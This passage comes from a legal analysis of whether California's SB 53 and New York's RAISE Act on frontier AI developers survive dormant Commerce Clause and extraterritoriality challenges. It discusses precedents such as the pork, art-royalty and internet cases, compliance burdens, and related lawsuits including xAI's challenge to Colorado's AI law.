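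Developers cannot rely directly on the drug decision to challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the Eighth Circuit repeatedly described the constitutional problem as control of prices, which neither law regulates. A developer would need a court to extend the reasoning to safety rules. The Eighth Circuit's comparison with *MITE*, which was not about price controls, gives some support for that extension.

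Courts also disagree about state drug-price laws. The Fourth Circuit struck down Maryland's law in 2018, but a federal district judge in Illinois refused to block a similar law there in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The judge thought the manufacturers' extraterritoriality claim would probably fail. The manufacturers appealed to the Seventh Circuit, and *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports their appeal.

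### The precedents that matter in California

The Eighth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in California or New York. A federal court hearing a challenge to SB 53 would start with *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), which an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit decided. California required anyone selling fine art to pay the artist 5% of the price if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. Artists sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay for royalties, including on sales in other states.

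The Ninth Circuit struck down the rule for out-of-state sales. It gave the example of a Californian with a second home in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a New York friend. California would require a royalty even if the sculpture, the artist and the buyer had never been to the state. The court found this an easy case under *Healy*. It distinguished two earlier decisions, one upholding California's rules for fuel consumed in the state and the other upholding its ban on in-state sales of certain foie gras, because those rules regulated conduct inside California.

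One judge agreed that California could not impose duties on New York auction houses for New York sales, but thought the state could make its own residents share their proceeds. That partial dissent has become more persuasive since 2023, when the Supreme Court said that broad language like the *Healy* sentence the majority relied on should not be read as a general rule. The Court's footnote about *MITE* also refers to people with "no connection" to the state, which does not describe a seller who lives in California.

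*Sam Francis* still binds federal district judges in California unless it is clearly irreconcilable with a later Supreme Court decision. It probably is not, because the Supreme Court left open whether a state may directly regulate out-of-state transactions. California state courts may consider Ninth Circuit decisions persuasive but do not have to follow them. This would matter if the Attorney General sued a developer in state court before the developer could bring a federal challenge.

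Two later rulings show how far California can regulate a company's activities elsewhere when the company has a connection with the state. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to laws that restrict the owners of California card rooms from investing in casinos elsewhere. The same year, a federal district judge in Los Angeles dismissed dormant Commerce Clause claims against the state's climate disclosure laws, one of which requires large companies doing business in California to report emissions from their operations worldwide. The climate laws are more comparable to SB 53 because they also require disclosure about activities in other places, although SB 53 does not expressly require that a company do business in California.

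### The internet cases in New York

An older line of New York cases about the internet at first seems very favorable to developers. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal district judge blocked a New York law against using the internet to send sexual material harmful to minors. She reasoned that website operators could not keep New Yorkers out, so the law would apply to communications between people in other states. She also thought that the internet, like the railroads, needed uniform national rules.

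The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal district courts in New York, adopted similar reasoning in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), a challenge to a Vermont law. Someone in Connecticut who posted material online for others in that state had to assume that a Vermonter might see it, and so had to obey Vermont's law or risk prosecution there. The court concluded that Vermont had projected its law onto the rest of the country, and it doubted that a state could regulate the internet without doing so.

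*Dean* remains the precedent that an AI developer would most like to use, but its premise that online publishers cannot keep material out of one state is now weaker. A company selling access to a model knows its customers' billing addresses and can block most users from a particular state. *Dean*'s reasoning fits open weights better, because a developer that posts them on a public site may have no practical way to keep them out of one state. The Second Circuit had moved away from a general immunity for online business by 2007, when it rejected a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to Connecticut's gift card rules, including their application to cards sold online to people in Connecticut. The Supreme Court also undermined *Pataki* indirectly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* by relying on a 2001 article by Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, which is best known for arguing that *Pataki*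 misunderstood both the technology and the Constitution.

New York can also rely on *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), a Second Circuit decision about Vermont's labeling rule for lamps containing mercury. Manufacturers argued that the rule would force them to label lamps for every state, because they could not easily separate those bound for Vermont. The court answered that any labels in other states would result from how the manufacturers chose to organize production, and that they could change their distribution systems or stop selling in Vermont.

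The most recent important decision is the Second Circuit's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). Gun companies challenged a New York law that makes them liable for contributing to dangerous conditions in the state through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. They argued that the law regulated commerce wholly outside New York. The court rejected this argument because each part of the law required a connection with New York, according to Everytown Law's *City's Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Authority* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 15 June 2026, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*.

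The RAISE Act also requires a connection with New York, so the gun case makes it difficult for developers to have the whole act struck down as extraterritorial. But the gun companies sued before New York had enforced the law against them, so the decision gives less guidance about how a law applies to an individual developer whose connection with the state is slight or accidental.

### Frazier's case against the AI laws

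Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, has made the most developed argument that these laws reach too far. In his Regulatory Review essay, *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he writes that training a frontier model takes months and that a developer cannot produce a separate model for each state's rules. If New York makes a company change its training, people in Ohio and Texas get the changed model too, although they had no vote in New York. Frazier also argues that Congress's failure to act gives states no extra power.

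Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the bill would protect people throughout the "city, state, country, and world" from extreme dangers. Frazier considers this a tacit admission that legislators were trying to regulate beyond the state's borders.

In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) doubts that the dormant Commerce Clause is still a reliable way to challenge such laws. He proposes that courts strike down state laws that close off national markets, fragment a subject that needs a uniform national rule, or impede sustained federal initiatives. He derives this test from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), which arose when Washington State refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough service.

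Frazier argues that the RAISE Act fails the uniformity part of his test. He mainly compares it to the Arizona law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), which limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. Railroads had to break up longer trains before they crossed Arizona, so one state's rule disrupted a national network. He expects something similar in AI, where the most restrictive state would effectively control how companies build models for the whole country.

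Frazier's account of training is broadly right, but it does not fit what these laws now require. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act specifies how a developer must train a model, and a developer could probably satisfy both states with one safety framework that it writes itself. Frazier does not identify a training practice that one state requires and the other forbids. His argument was stronger against SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, and against the original RAISE Act, which included a ban on risky releases. It would become stronger again if states set conflicting technical standards.

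Frazier also does not overcome a difficulty with the train comparison. The pork producers relied on the same transportation cases, and the Supreme Court replied that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." It said the Commerce Clause only rarely bars states from regulating a whole subject, and only when a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of goods. A model is more like a railroad than pork is, since people across the country use the same system. But filing an incident report in New York does not require a Texas company to alter its model or interrupt service to Ohio. Frazier acknowledges that each part of his test rests on only a handful of cases and needs much more support.

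The quotation from Bores is weak evidence. Other statements put New Yorkers first. In an opinion piece urging Governor Hochul to sign the bill, Bores (2025) wrote that New Yorkers deserved AI's benefits without its worst risks, though he also hoped that other states would follow. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the bill's Senate sponsor, said that the bill would protect New Yorkers. These statements are consistent with the one Frazier quotes, because a safety measure that prevents a model from helping someone make a pathogen protects people both in New York and elsewhere.

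A wish to protect outsiders also differs from the motive that usually makes a state law invalid under the dormant Commerce Clause, which is a wish to favor local businesses over outsiders. Frazier could make better use of the quotation under *BMW v. Gore* (1996). In that case an Alabama jury had awarded large punitive damages over BMW's practice of selling repainted cars as new, and the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. A developer could argue that Bores had announced that aim, but the argument would still require a penalty that punished conduct elsewhere. A fine for failing to publish a report on a model offered in New York would punish conduct connected with New York.

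The complaint that a state is regulating people who cannot vote there is more serious, but it applies equally to Proposition 12, since Iowa farmers could not vote in California either. The Supreme Court answered that companies selling in several states must normally obey each state's laws, and that an industry wanting one national rule can ask Congress for it.

*The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* argues that confining state law strictly to state borders would be disruptive and would harm legitimate state interests. But it also warns that states increasingly use their laws to spread their values, on subjects from abortion to investment, and that the Court has removed some restraints without explaining what should replace them. It predicts that *Pike* balancing will set the outer limit. This is probably the best scholarly argument for tolerating laws like the RAISE Act, but it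 is far from endorsing a general license to regulate other states.

### A laboratory with no deployment in California

The Texas laboratory discussed earlier uses its frontier model only internally and has no customers, employees or computers in California. A court would probably avoid the constitutional question by reading SB 53 narrowly. If the court read the act literally, the laboratory should win on the constitutional question.

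California could not rely on its power to set conditions on products, because the laboratory offers no product there. The state would have to argue that a dangerous model in Texas could harm Californians, but *Strassheim* requires more than a possible harm. The laboratory did not intend to hurt anyone in California, and its failure to send a risk summary to Sacramento would not by itself injure anyone. In federal court, the laboratory could also cite *Sam Francis*. Its position would be stronger than the art sellers' in that case, because they lived in California.

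California might reply that it is only asking for information, which is less intrusive than a ban, but it would still need some authority over the company before it could fine it for not answering. SB 53 also goes further than disclosure, because it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. A fine for breaking that framework would penalize a Texas company for how it ran its research in Texas.

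California could also make the technical argument that *MITE* and *Sam Francis* concerned transactions, while a company using its own model is not selling anything. A court might therefore doubt that the dormant Commerce Clause applies. This would not help California much, because the laboratory could still rely on *Shutts* and the limits on one state's authority over another, both of which protect companies with no connection to the state.

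The result is less certain if the laboratory sells an older model to Californians and keeps a more powerful one for internal use. California could compare SB 53 to its climate disclosure laws and argue that it can require a company doing business in the state to report on its activities elsewhere. The laboratory would answer that Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California and did not regulate the rest of a farmer's herd.

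Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, argues in the laboratory's favor that having some business or employees in a state may not be enough to justify regulation of AI work elsewhere that has only minimal effects in the state. California would have a reasonable case for requiring summaries of the internal model's risks, but a weaker one for fining the laboratory over how it handled a model that no Californian could use.

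### A model deployed in New York but trained elsewhere

If the Texas laboratory sells access to its model to customers in Buffalo, New York's argument should succeed. The laboratory chose to offer the model in the state, just as farmers chose to supply pork to California, and the RAISE Act applies because of that choice. Arnold & Porter, although writing for an industry group, also thinks states have a relatively strong legal position when they regulate AI deployed or sold within their borders.

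New York's RAISE Act is in one respect milder than California's Proposition 12, which banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in a prohibited way. The Act lets the laboratory sell a model trained by any method, provided that it publishes the required documents, follows its own framework and reports serious incidents. Frazier's objection that a company trains a model only once does not help the laboratory, because the Second Circuit rejected a similar argument from the lamp manufacturers. The laboratory can also block customers in New York.

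The duty to follow the framework raises the hardest problem. Suppose the laboratory has promised to pause training if a model shows a certain level of knowledge about biological weapons. In March the model reaches that level, but the laboratory continues training. In June the laboratory starts selling the model in New York. If New York fined the laboratory for the March decision, the laboratory could argue that the state was directly regulating conduct in Texas at a time when the model had no connection with New York.

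New York could point out that farmers in Iowa also confined their pigs before any pork reached California. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the violation under Proposition 12 was the sale of the pork. New York would be safer if it based its case on the laboratory's conduct in June, for instance by alleging that the company misled New Yorkers by saying it was following its framework. The Constitution clearly allows a state to penalize false statements to its residents about a product on sale there.

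The laboratory has a stronger case if another company brings the model into the state. Suppose the laboratory licenses the model only to a cloud company in Virginia, which resells access to customers in New York. This looks more like the Minnesota drug case, in which the manufacturer dealt with a wholesaler and the product reached the state later. Arnold & Porter warns that a state is more vulnerable to a legal challenge when it regulates a developer because of consumer activity that the developer could not control, though the firm is unsure whether the drug ruling extends beyond prices.

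Much would depend on what the laboratory knew and agreed to. If its contract allowed resale throughout the United States and gave the laboratory a share of every sale, New York could fairly treat the resale as part of the laboratory's plan. If the contract prohibited sales in New York and the cloud company sold there anyway, New York would be trying to regulate a Texas developer because of a Virginia company's breach of contract.

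## Do the burdens on interstate commerce outweigh the local benefits?

A state law can respect the limits on regulating conduct elsewhere and still violate the dormant Commerce Clause if it discriminates against outside businesses or burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state. Courts strike down almost every law they find discriminatory, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer little evidence of discrimination. Opponents of state AI laws mostly argue that the burdens are excessive.

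### Do the laws favor local developers?

A law discriminates when it treats in-state businesses better than their out-of-state competitors, through its wording, purpose or practical effect. Such a law survives only if the state shows that it serves a legitimate purpose that no neutral rule could serve as well. In Andreessen Horowitz's panel discussion *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gives two classic examples of discrimination: New Jersey closed its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii gave tax breaks to liquor made from local produce.

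Neither AI law treats commercial developers differently according to where they are based. A San Francisco lab and an Austin lab with the same computing power and revenue have the same duties. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an Andreessen Horowitz essay critical of these laws, accepts that few recent AI proposals explicitly discriminate. *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”* (Farlow), a law student's post for Vanderbilt, reaches the same conclusion about the main state AI laws.

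A challenger might do better by pointing to practical effects, at least in New York. Most of the best-known frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 burdens the state's own companies, while the RAISE Act mainly burdens outsiders. But in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations, although Maryland had no oil producers and the whole burden fell on outside companies. The ban did not shift those companies' business to local firms, and the RAISE Act does not either.

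The act does favor New York in one way, by exempting academic research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York state". Columbia could train a frontier model for research without being subject to the act, while Stanford would have to comply if it trained one and offered it to researchers in New York. Stanford's revenue is high enough for the Attorney General to seek a fine for a violation.

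Stanford could make a respectable argument that exempting only in-state universities is discrimination. Its nonprofit status would not defeat the claim, because in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favored charities serving mainly Maine residents. A Texas company selling access to a model would have more trouble. In *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997), the Court required a challenger to compare businesses that compete with each other, and a Columbia research group that publishes papers hardly competes with the company. Even if Stanford won, a court could strike out the exemption or extend it to outside universities, and the act's severability clause would preserve the rest.

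### What remains of *Pike* balancing

In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced the company to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Court's test applies to even-handed laws that serve a legitimate local interest and affect interstate commerce only incidentally. Courts uphold such a law unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". They also consider whether the state could serve the same interest with less effect on other states.

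The pork producers who challenged California's Proposition 12 argued that it failed this test. They lost at the Supreme Court in 2023, but the justices disagreed about whether judges could weigh the law's costs against its moral and health benefits, and whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden.

| Justices | Can courts weigh these burdens and benefits? | Did the complaint describe a substantial burden? | Vote on the *Pike* claim |
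|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the Ninth Circuit |

Six justices kept *Pike* balancing, and five thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. The producers still lost because only four justices agreed with them on both points. Only four justices found the burden insufficient, and the four dissenters would have let the lower court weigh the burden against the law's benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy incorrectly write that a majority found the burden insufficient and that the dissenters would have invalidated the law.

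Mezzina explains in the a16z discussion that this leaves trial judges in an awkward position. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no explanation has a majority, lower courts must follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. That is probably the four-justice view that the burden was not substantial, even though five justices disagreed with it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, called that part of the opinion controlling.

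If he is right, the threshold is high. The producers had alleged that farmers would need $290 million to $348 million in new capital and that production costs would rise by 9.2%. The four justices relied on *Exxon* for the principle that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies or their preferred ways of operating. Farmers could change their methods, separate the pork meant for California, or stop selling there.

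In his U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts looked for harm beyond the cost of compliance. He stressed the allegation that the national pork market is so interconnected that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply. This is the most promising argument for an AI developer, but it requires evidence that a state's rule disrupts the market for everyone, and large legal bills would not be enough.

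Some critics of state regulation concede how much the doctrine has weakened. Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, urged the Justice Department to rely mainly on federal statutes that displace state law. They also called large states' influence over national standards a kind of "regulatory protectionism". Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices in the pork case, had already rejected the idea that California's market size made its law more suspect. He reasoned that this idea would give voters in small states more power over sales in their own state than voters in large ones.

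### The argument from a single training run

The challengers distinguish AI from pork mainly on the ground that a developer cannot train a separate model for each state. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, an essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Frazier argues that farmers can afford to build new pig pens for the California market, but that training a second frontier model for the Bay Area would be a billion-dollar undertaking and no laboratory could afford 50 training runs.

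Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that models are sensitive to small changes in training. They compare state AI rules to Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981). Neighboring states allowed the trucks, so haulers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads into smaller vehicles.

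Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI companies lack the choices that pork producers had. A company cannot keep an open-weight model out of a state. A company that publishes a safety document covering only one state's risks would probably violate the law. And many companies offer free versions of their models, which have no price to raise.

Frazier is right that nobody will train 50 frontier models, but his argument fails, mainly because the current duties do not require different training. He also understates how much a developer can vary a model after training. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original run, and a company can put different filters in front of the same model for different customers.

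A developer can publish a framework, a transparency report or a summary of internal risks without changing its model. It can also report incidents, and avoid misleading statements by checking what it publishes. Having only one model makes these tasks easier, since the same documents can describe it everywhere.

The duty to follow the published framework could affect training. If a developer promises to pause a run when a model shows dangerous knowledge of biology, it must pause or risk a fine. But the developer chose that promise, and can change it by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could also promise little from the start, since according to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. New York's law requires detail, which leaves less room to promise little, but it does not specify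 any mitigation either.

Frazier's argument was stronger against the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases and required "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. A company whose model could help someone make a pathogen might have had to retrain it, add stronger filters or keep it out of New York. If California had defined unreasonable risk differently, the stricter state could have determined which version of the model most Americans got.

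New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Senate text of the chapter amendment, removed both the safeguards duty and the ban. It also dropped two provisions noted in Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). One extended the act to smaller models derived from large ones by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The other defined large developers using a $100 million threshold for spending on computing.

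In a September 2025 essay, Perault and Ramaswamy imagined a developer in Washington State that could not release an open model because someone alleged an unreasonable risk in New York. This example, their most alarming, depends on a release ban that is no longer in New York's act. Frazier and Thierer, writing after the governor had signed the act, acknowledge that both states' final laws are more moderate than earlier versions. New York's supervising office can still add to the burden by regulation, but the act mentions only further reporting and publication requirements. A regulation that restored the ban would probably exceed the office's authority.

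### What compliance might cost

There are no reliable estimates of the cost to developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to state agencies. The nearest official figure comes from a federal rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required quarterly reports from companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called that estimate far too low.

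Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, instead asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that the federal rule would take in its first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official projections for this rule and two California privacy rules may be too optimistic. For the federal rule, though, one model's estimate was below the official figure and another's was close to it. He called all the estimates "heroic", and the fourfold spread for this one rule supports that description.

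He later used a similar method for the 2025 RAISE bill in AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. A separate, unverified estimate that a user generated with Claude, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, put compliance work at 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These figures are little more than guesses, and they concern a version of the bill that the amendment has since replaced.

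Even so, it gives a sense of scale. California's economists used about $101 an hour for lawyers' work on the privacy rules. At that rate, 2,800 hours would cost about $280,000, or less than 0.06% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. At $500 an hour for outside counsel, it would be $1.4 million, still less than 0.3%. The true figure could be several times higher and still be well below the costs that four justices found unpersuasive in the pork case.

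These figures also weaken Perault and Ramaswamy's warning that New York could end free access to AI throughout the country. Their concern for start-ups is more reasonable in principle, because a small company may have no lawyer. But a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has much less paperwork, mainly a short transparency report and a report of any critical safety incident.

### Different deadlines and filings

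State rules can also burden commerce by contradicting each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have one kind of mudguard while Arkansas required another. Switching mudguards to drive between the two states could take two to four hours of dangerous work. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule.

A developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents by following New York's. Both states set a 24-hour limit when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In other cases, California allows 15 days from discovery, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. New York allows 72 hours, and that period can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York lets the developer amend its report later,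 so the developer need not finish investigating before it reports.

Conflicts could multiply if more states legislate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, already treats the act as another separate state standard, while Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that states will copy the early laws. Farlow fears that a patchwork of state laws could halt AI development, and he thinks a court would find that burden excessive. He might be right if that happened, but a challenger would need to identify rules that actually conflict, and possible future conflicts are weak evidence against current laws.

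The RAISE Act also has ways to limit conflicts. A developer may redact a published document where necessary to comply with another state's law or a federal law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* points out that New York's office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services has a similar power. The federal rule must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that chooses the federal rule but fails to meet it violates state law. New York also requires copies of the federal reports. If both states approved the same federal rule, a developer could follow one reporting procedure instead of two. However, neither office has to approve any federal rule, and the option does not cover safety frameworks.

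New York's disclosure statement is harder to combine with anything California requires. A large developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership changes, and a privately held company must list anyone who owned 5% or more at any time in the previous five years. Large developers must also pay a share of the office's running costs, which the act does not cap. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, perhaps more than it spent on the rest of its compliance.

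In the a16z discussion, held before Governor Hochul signed the act, the appellate lawyer William Jay accepted that a filing requirement might not be a large burden under a balancing test. He was more worried that it was the "camel's nose into the tent". He described such rules as preventing a company from deploying a model anywhere until it had filed paperwork with one state. That would be a serious problem, but the final New York provision covers only activity at least partly in the state, so a developer that has not filed can still sell in Ohio.

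### Does protection for outsiders count?

Under *Pike*, courts weigh a law's burdens on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but the catastrophe that these laws are meant to prevent might happen anywhere. If a model helped someone release a pathogen in Chicago, most of the early victims would live outside California and New York.

The challengers' best precedent on this point is *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). The justices split over whether the Illinois takeover law was invalid for regulating commerce in other states, but a majority agreed that it failed *Pike* balancing. They held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders, so benefits to them did not count. By the same reasoning, New York could not justify the RAISE Act by the lives it might save outside the state.

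But a state can make its case without counting those lives. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the country $1 trillion and SB 53 reduced its yearly probability by one in 10,000. The expected benefit would be $100 million a year. California has about 12% of the population, so its share would be roughly $12 million, more than ten developers would spend at $1 million each. These probabilities and losses are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the example shows only that a small local share of a very large loss can still be substantial.

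Perault and Ramaswamy also question the benefits, arguing that procedures and disclosures do not make models safer and that a malicious developer could complete the paperwork and still release something harmful. *Kassel* supports their argument because the justices examined the evidence on truck safety and did not believe Iowa's claims. Mezzina thinks courts in such cases look for "red flags", meaning very severe burdens or very speculative benefits.

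There is little evidence that transparency laws prevent catastrophes, and New York's amendment weakened the state's case. Legislators removed the ban on risky releases, which reduced the act's burden but also eliminated the provision that would have protected people most directly. New York now has to defend the act mainly by the value of the information it provides. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died or was injured, the supervising office would learn of it within days and could alert other agencies. Businesses in the state could compare developers' safety practices before choosing a model. These benefits are local even if the model was trained elsewhere.

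The local benefits are probably enough to justify the burdens, because the current duties are light. In the pork case, even the producers conceded that states may often address "imperfectly understood" health risks from goods sold within their borders. That concession applies better to a model sold in New York than to one that a company uses only in its own Texas laboratory, because fewer New Yorkers would benefit from disclosure about the Texas model.

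*Pike* also lets a challenger propose a less burdensome alternative. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that states punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and discrimination. That would do little to prevent a pandemic, since prosecution comes only after people have died. It would be more practical for New York to accept a report or framework that a developer had already filed in California. New York's act lets the office designate federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute, but not another state's rules.

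## What have courts and Congress done so far?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so no court has ruled on how far either law reaches. The best guides are lawsuits over other state laws on AI and corporate disclosure. Most of the companies that brought them have relied on free speech arguments, and only two of the four main cases included a claim that the state had interfered with interstate commerce.

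| Case | State law | Commerce claim? | Latest reported development |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chamber of Commerce v. CARB* | California's climate disclosure laws | Yes, dismissed in 2025 | Appeals court blocked parts of the laws on speech grounds, November 2026 |
| *xAI v. Weiser* | Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination | Yes, no ruling | State agreed not to enforce the law against xAI, then repealed it |
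| *xAI v. Bonta* | California's training-data law | No | Law in force while an appeal continues |
| *xAI v. Ellison* | Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" | No | Appeals court put the law on hold, October 2026 |

### California's climate disclosure laws

The closest parallel to SB 53 is a pair of climate laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2023. Like SB 53, they select companies by revenue and require them to report on operations that may be mostly outside California. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) gives the thresholds. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million, the same figure as in SB 53, to publish a report on climate-related financial risks every two years.

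Unlike SB 53, both climate laws apply only to companies "doing business in California". The statutes do not define the phrase, so the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers them, borrowed from the state's tax code. Under that code, a company with no office or employees in California still does business there if its sales in the state exceed a threshold, which rises with inflation and was about $735,000 for 2024. A Texas laboratory would exceed that threshold with roughly 3,100 Californian subscribers paying $20 a month.

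The climate laws also cover only businesses organized under American law. They do not cover a company organized in France or China, although they may cover its American subsidiary. A ruling that upholds these laws is therefore useful evidence that California can regulate a Texas AI laboratory with customers in the state, but very little evidence that it can regulate a laboratory in Hangzhou.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and unduly burdened interstate commerce. The trial judge dismissed the commerce claim in February 2025 because the groups had not plausibly alleged that the laws discriminated against outside companies or substantially burdened interstate trade. That August he also denied their request for a preliminary injunction on the speech claim, which would have suspended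 the laws while the case continued.

The groups appealed, and on 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled partly in their favor. It held that SB 261 and SB 253's rule on "Scope 3" emissions probably violate the First Amendment. Scope 3 emissions come from sources a company does not own or control, such as its suppliers and customers. But *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the three judges let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The first of those reports were due the next day, according to *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (WilmerHale, 2026).

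The appeal was about speech, so the Ninth Circuit did not rule on the dismissal of the commerce claim. The groups can still challenge that dismissal once the trial court enters a final judgment. Until then, California can cite one trial judge's decision that the Commerce Clause lets it demand company-wide reports from businesses that sell in the state.

That decision fits best with the middle reading of SB 53, under which the law covers only developers with operations or users in California. It also supports the state's argument that it can require such a developer to report on a model kept for internal use. It does not support applying the law to a Texas laboratory with no Californian customers, because such a company would not have to file a climate report either.

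### xAI's case against Colorado

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has brought the most direct challenge to a state AI law's territorial reach. In April 2026 it sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, over a 2024 statute, SB 24-205. The statute required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as hiring, lending and medical care. Developers also had to disclose the risks to customers, the public and the Attorney General. Each violation could cost $20,000.

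The statute applied to developers doing business in Colorado and protected any "consumer", defined as a Colorado resident. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges that definition because it covers residents even when they are outside the state. Suppose a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado uses Grok under a contract with xAI, which is incorporated in Nevada and based in California. A doctor at one of the company's clinics uses Grok to make a decision about the care of a Coloradan who is traveling. xAI argued that it could be liable in Colorado even though the contract, the model's development and the medical decision all took place elsewhere.

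xAI accepted that a state law may have effects in other states after the Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision. It relied on the footnote in which the Court left open whether a state may directly regulate out-of-state transactions. It also cited the Due Process Clause and the principle that all states are equally sovereign, so its claim would not necessarily fail if a court decided that the Commerce Clause contains no separate rule against extraterritorial regulation.

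Its best precedent was *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down parts of a Minnesota law on dealers in gold and silver bullion. The law covered sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world, so a dealer could break it without making a sale in Minnesota. Colorado had drafted its AI law in much the same way.

But xAI also had to show that the law applied to it, or it would have had no right to sue, so it told the court that it did business in Colorado and had customers and many registered users there. The Supreme Court's footnote describes a law that governed people with "no connection" to the state, and xAI does not fit that description. The company could reply that its Colorado subscribers have nothing to do with a contract between a California developer and an out-of-state clinic. That reply is reasonable for the clinic example, but it would not exempt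 xAI from the statute when an employer in Denver uses Grok to screen job applicants.

Precedent in Colorado's federal courts was also against xAI. In *Energy and Environment Legal Institute v. Epel* (2015), the Tenth Circuit upheld Colorado's renewable energy quota and read the extraterritoriality cases as mostly about price controls. Neil Gorsuch wrote the opinion and later took a similar view in the pork case.

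A frontier developer could not reuse xAI's claim unchanged in a suit against New York. The RAISE Act applies based on a model's link to the state, and it does not extend to a model just because a New Yorker uses it while traveling elsewhere. SB 53 is more vulnerable to such a claim because it lacks even the "doing business" test that Colorado had. But SB 53 has no duty comparable to the Colorado law's duty of care over how a model treated people. xAI argued that this duty might force it to retrain Grok and change the product for the whole country.

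No judge ruled on these arguments. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later in April. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI then agreed not to ask for an injunction until Weiser had finished writing rules, and the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had decided that request.

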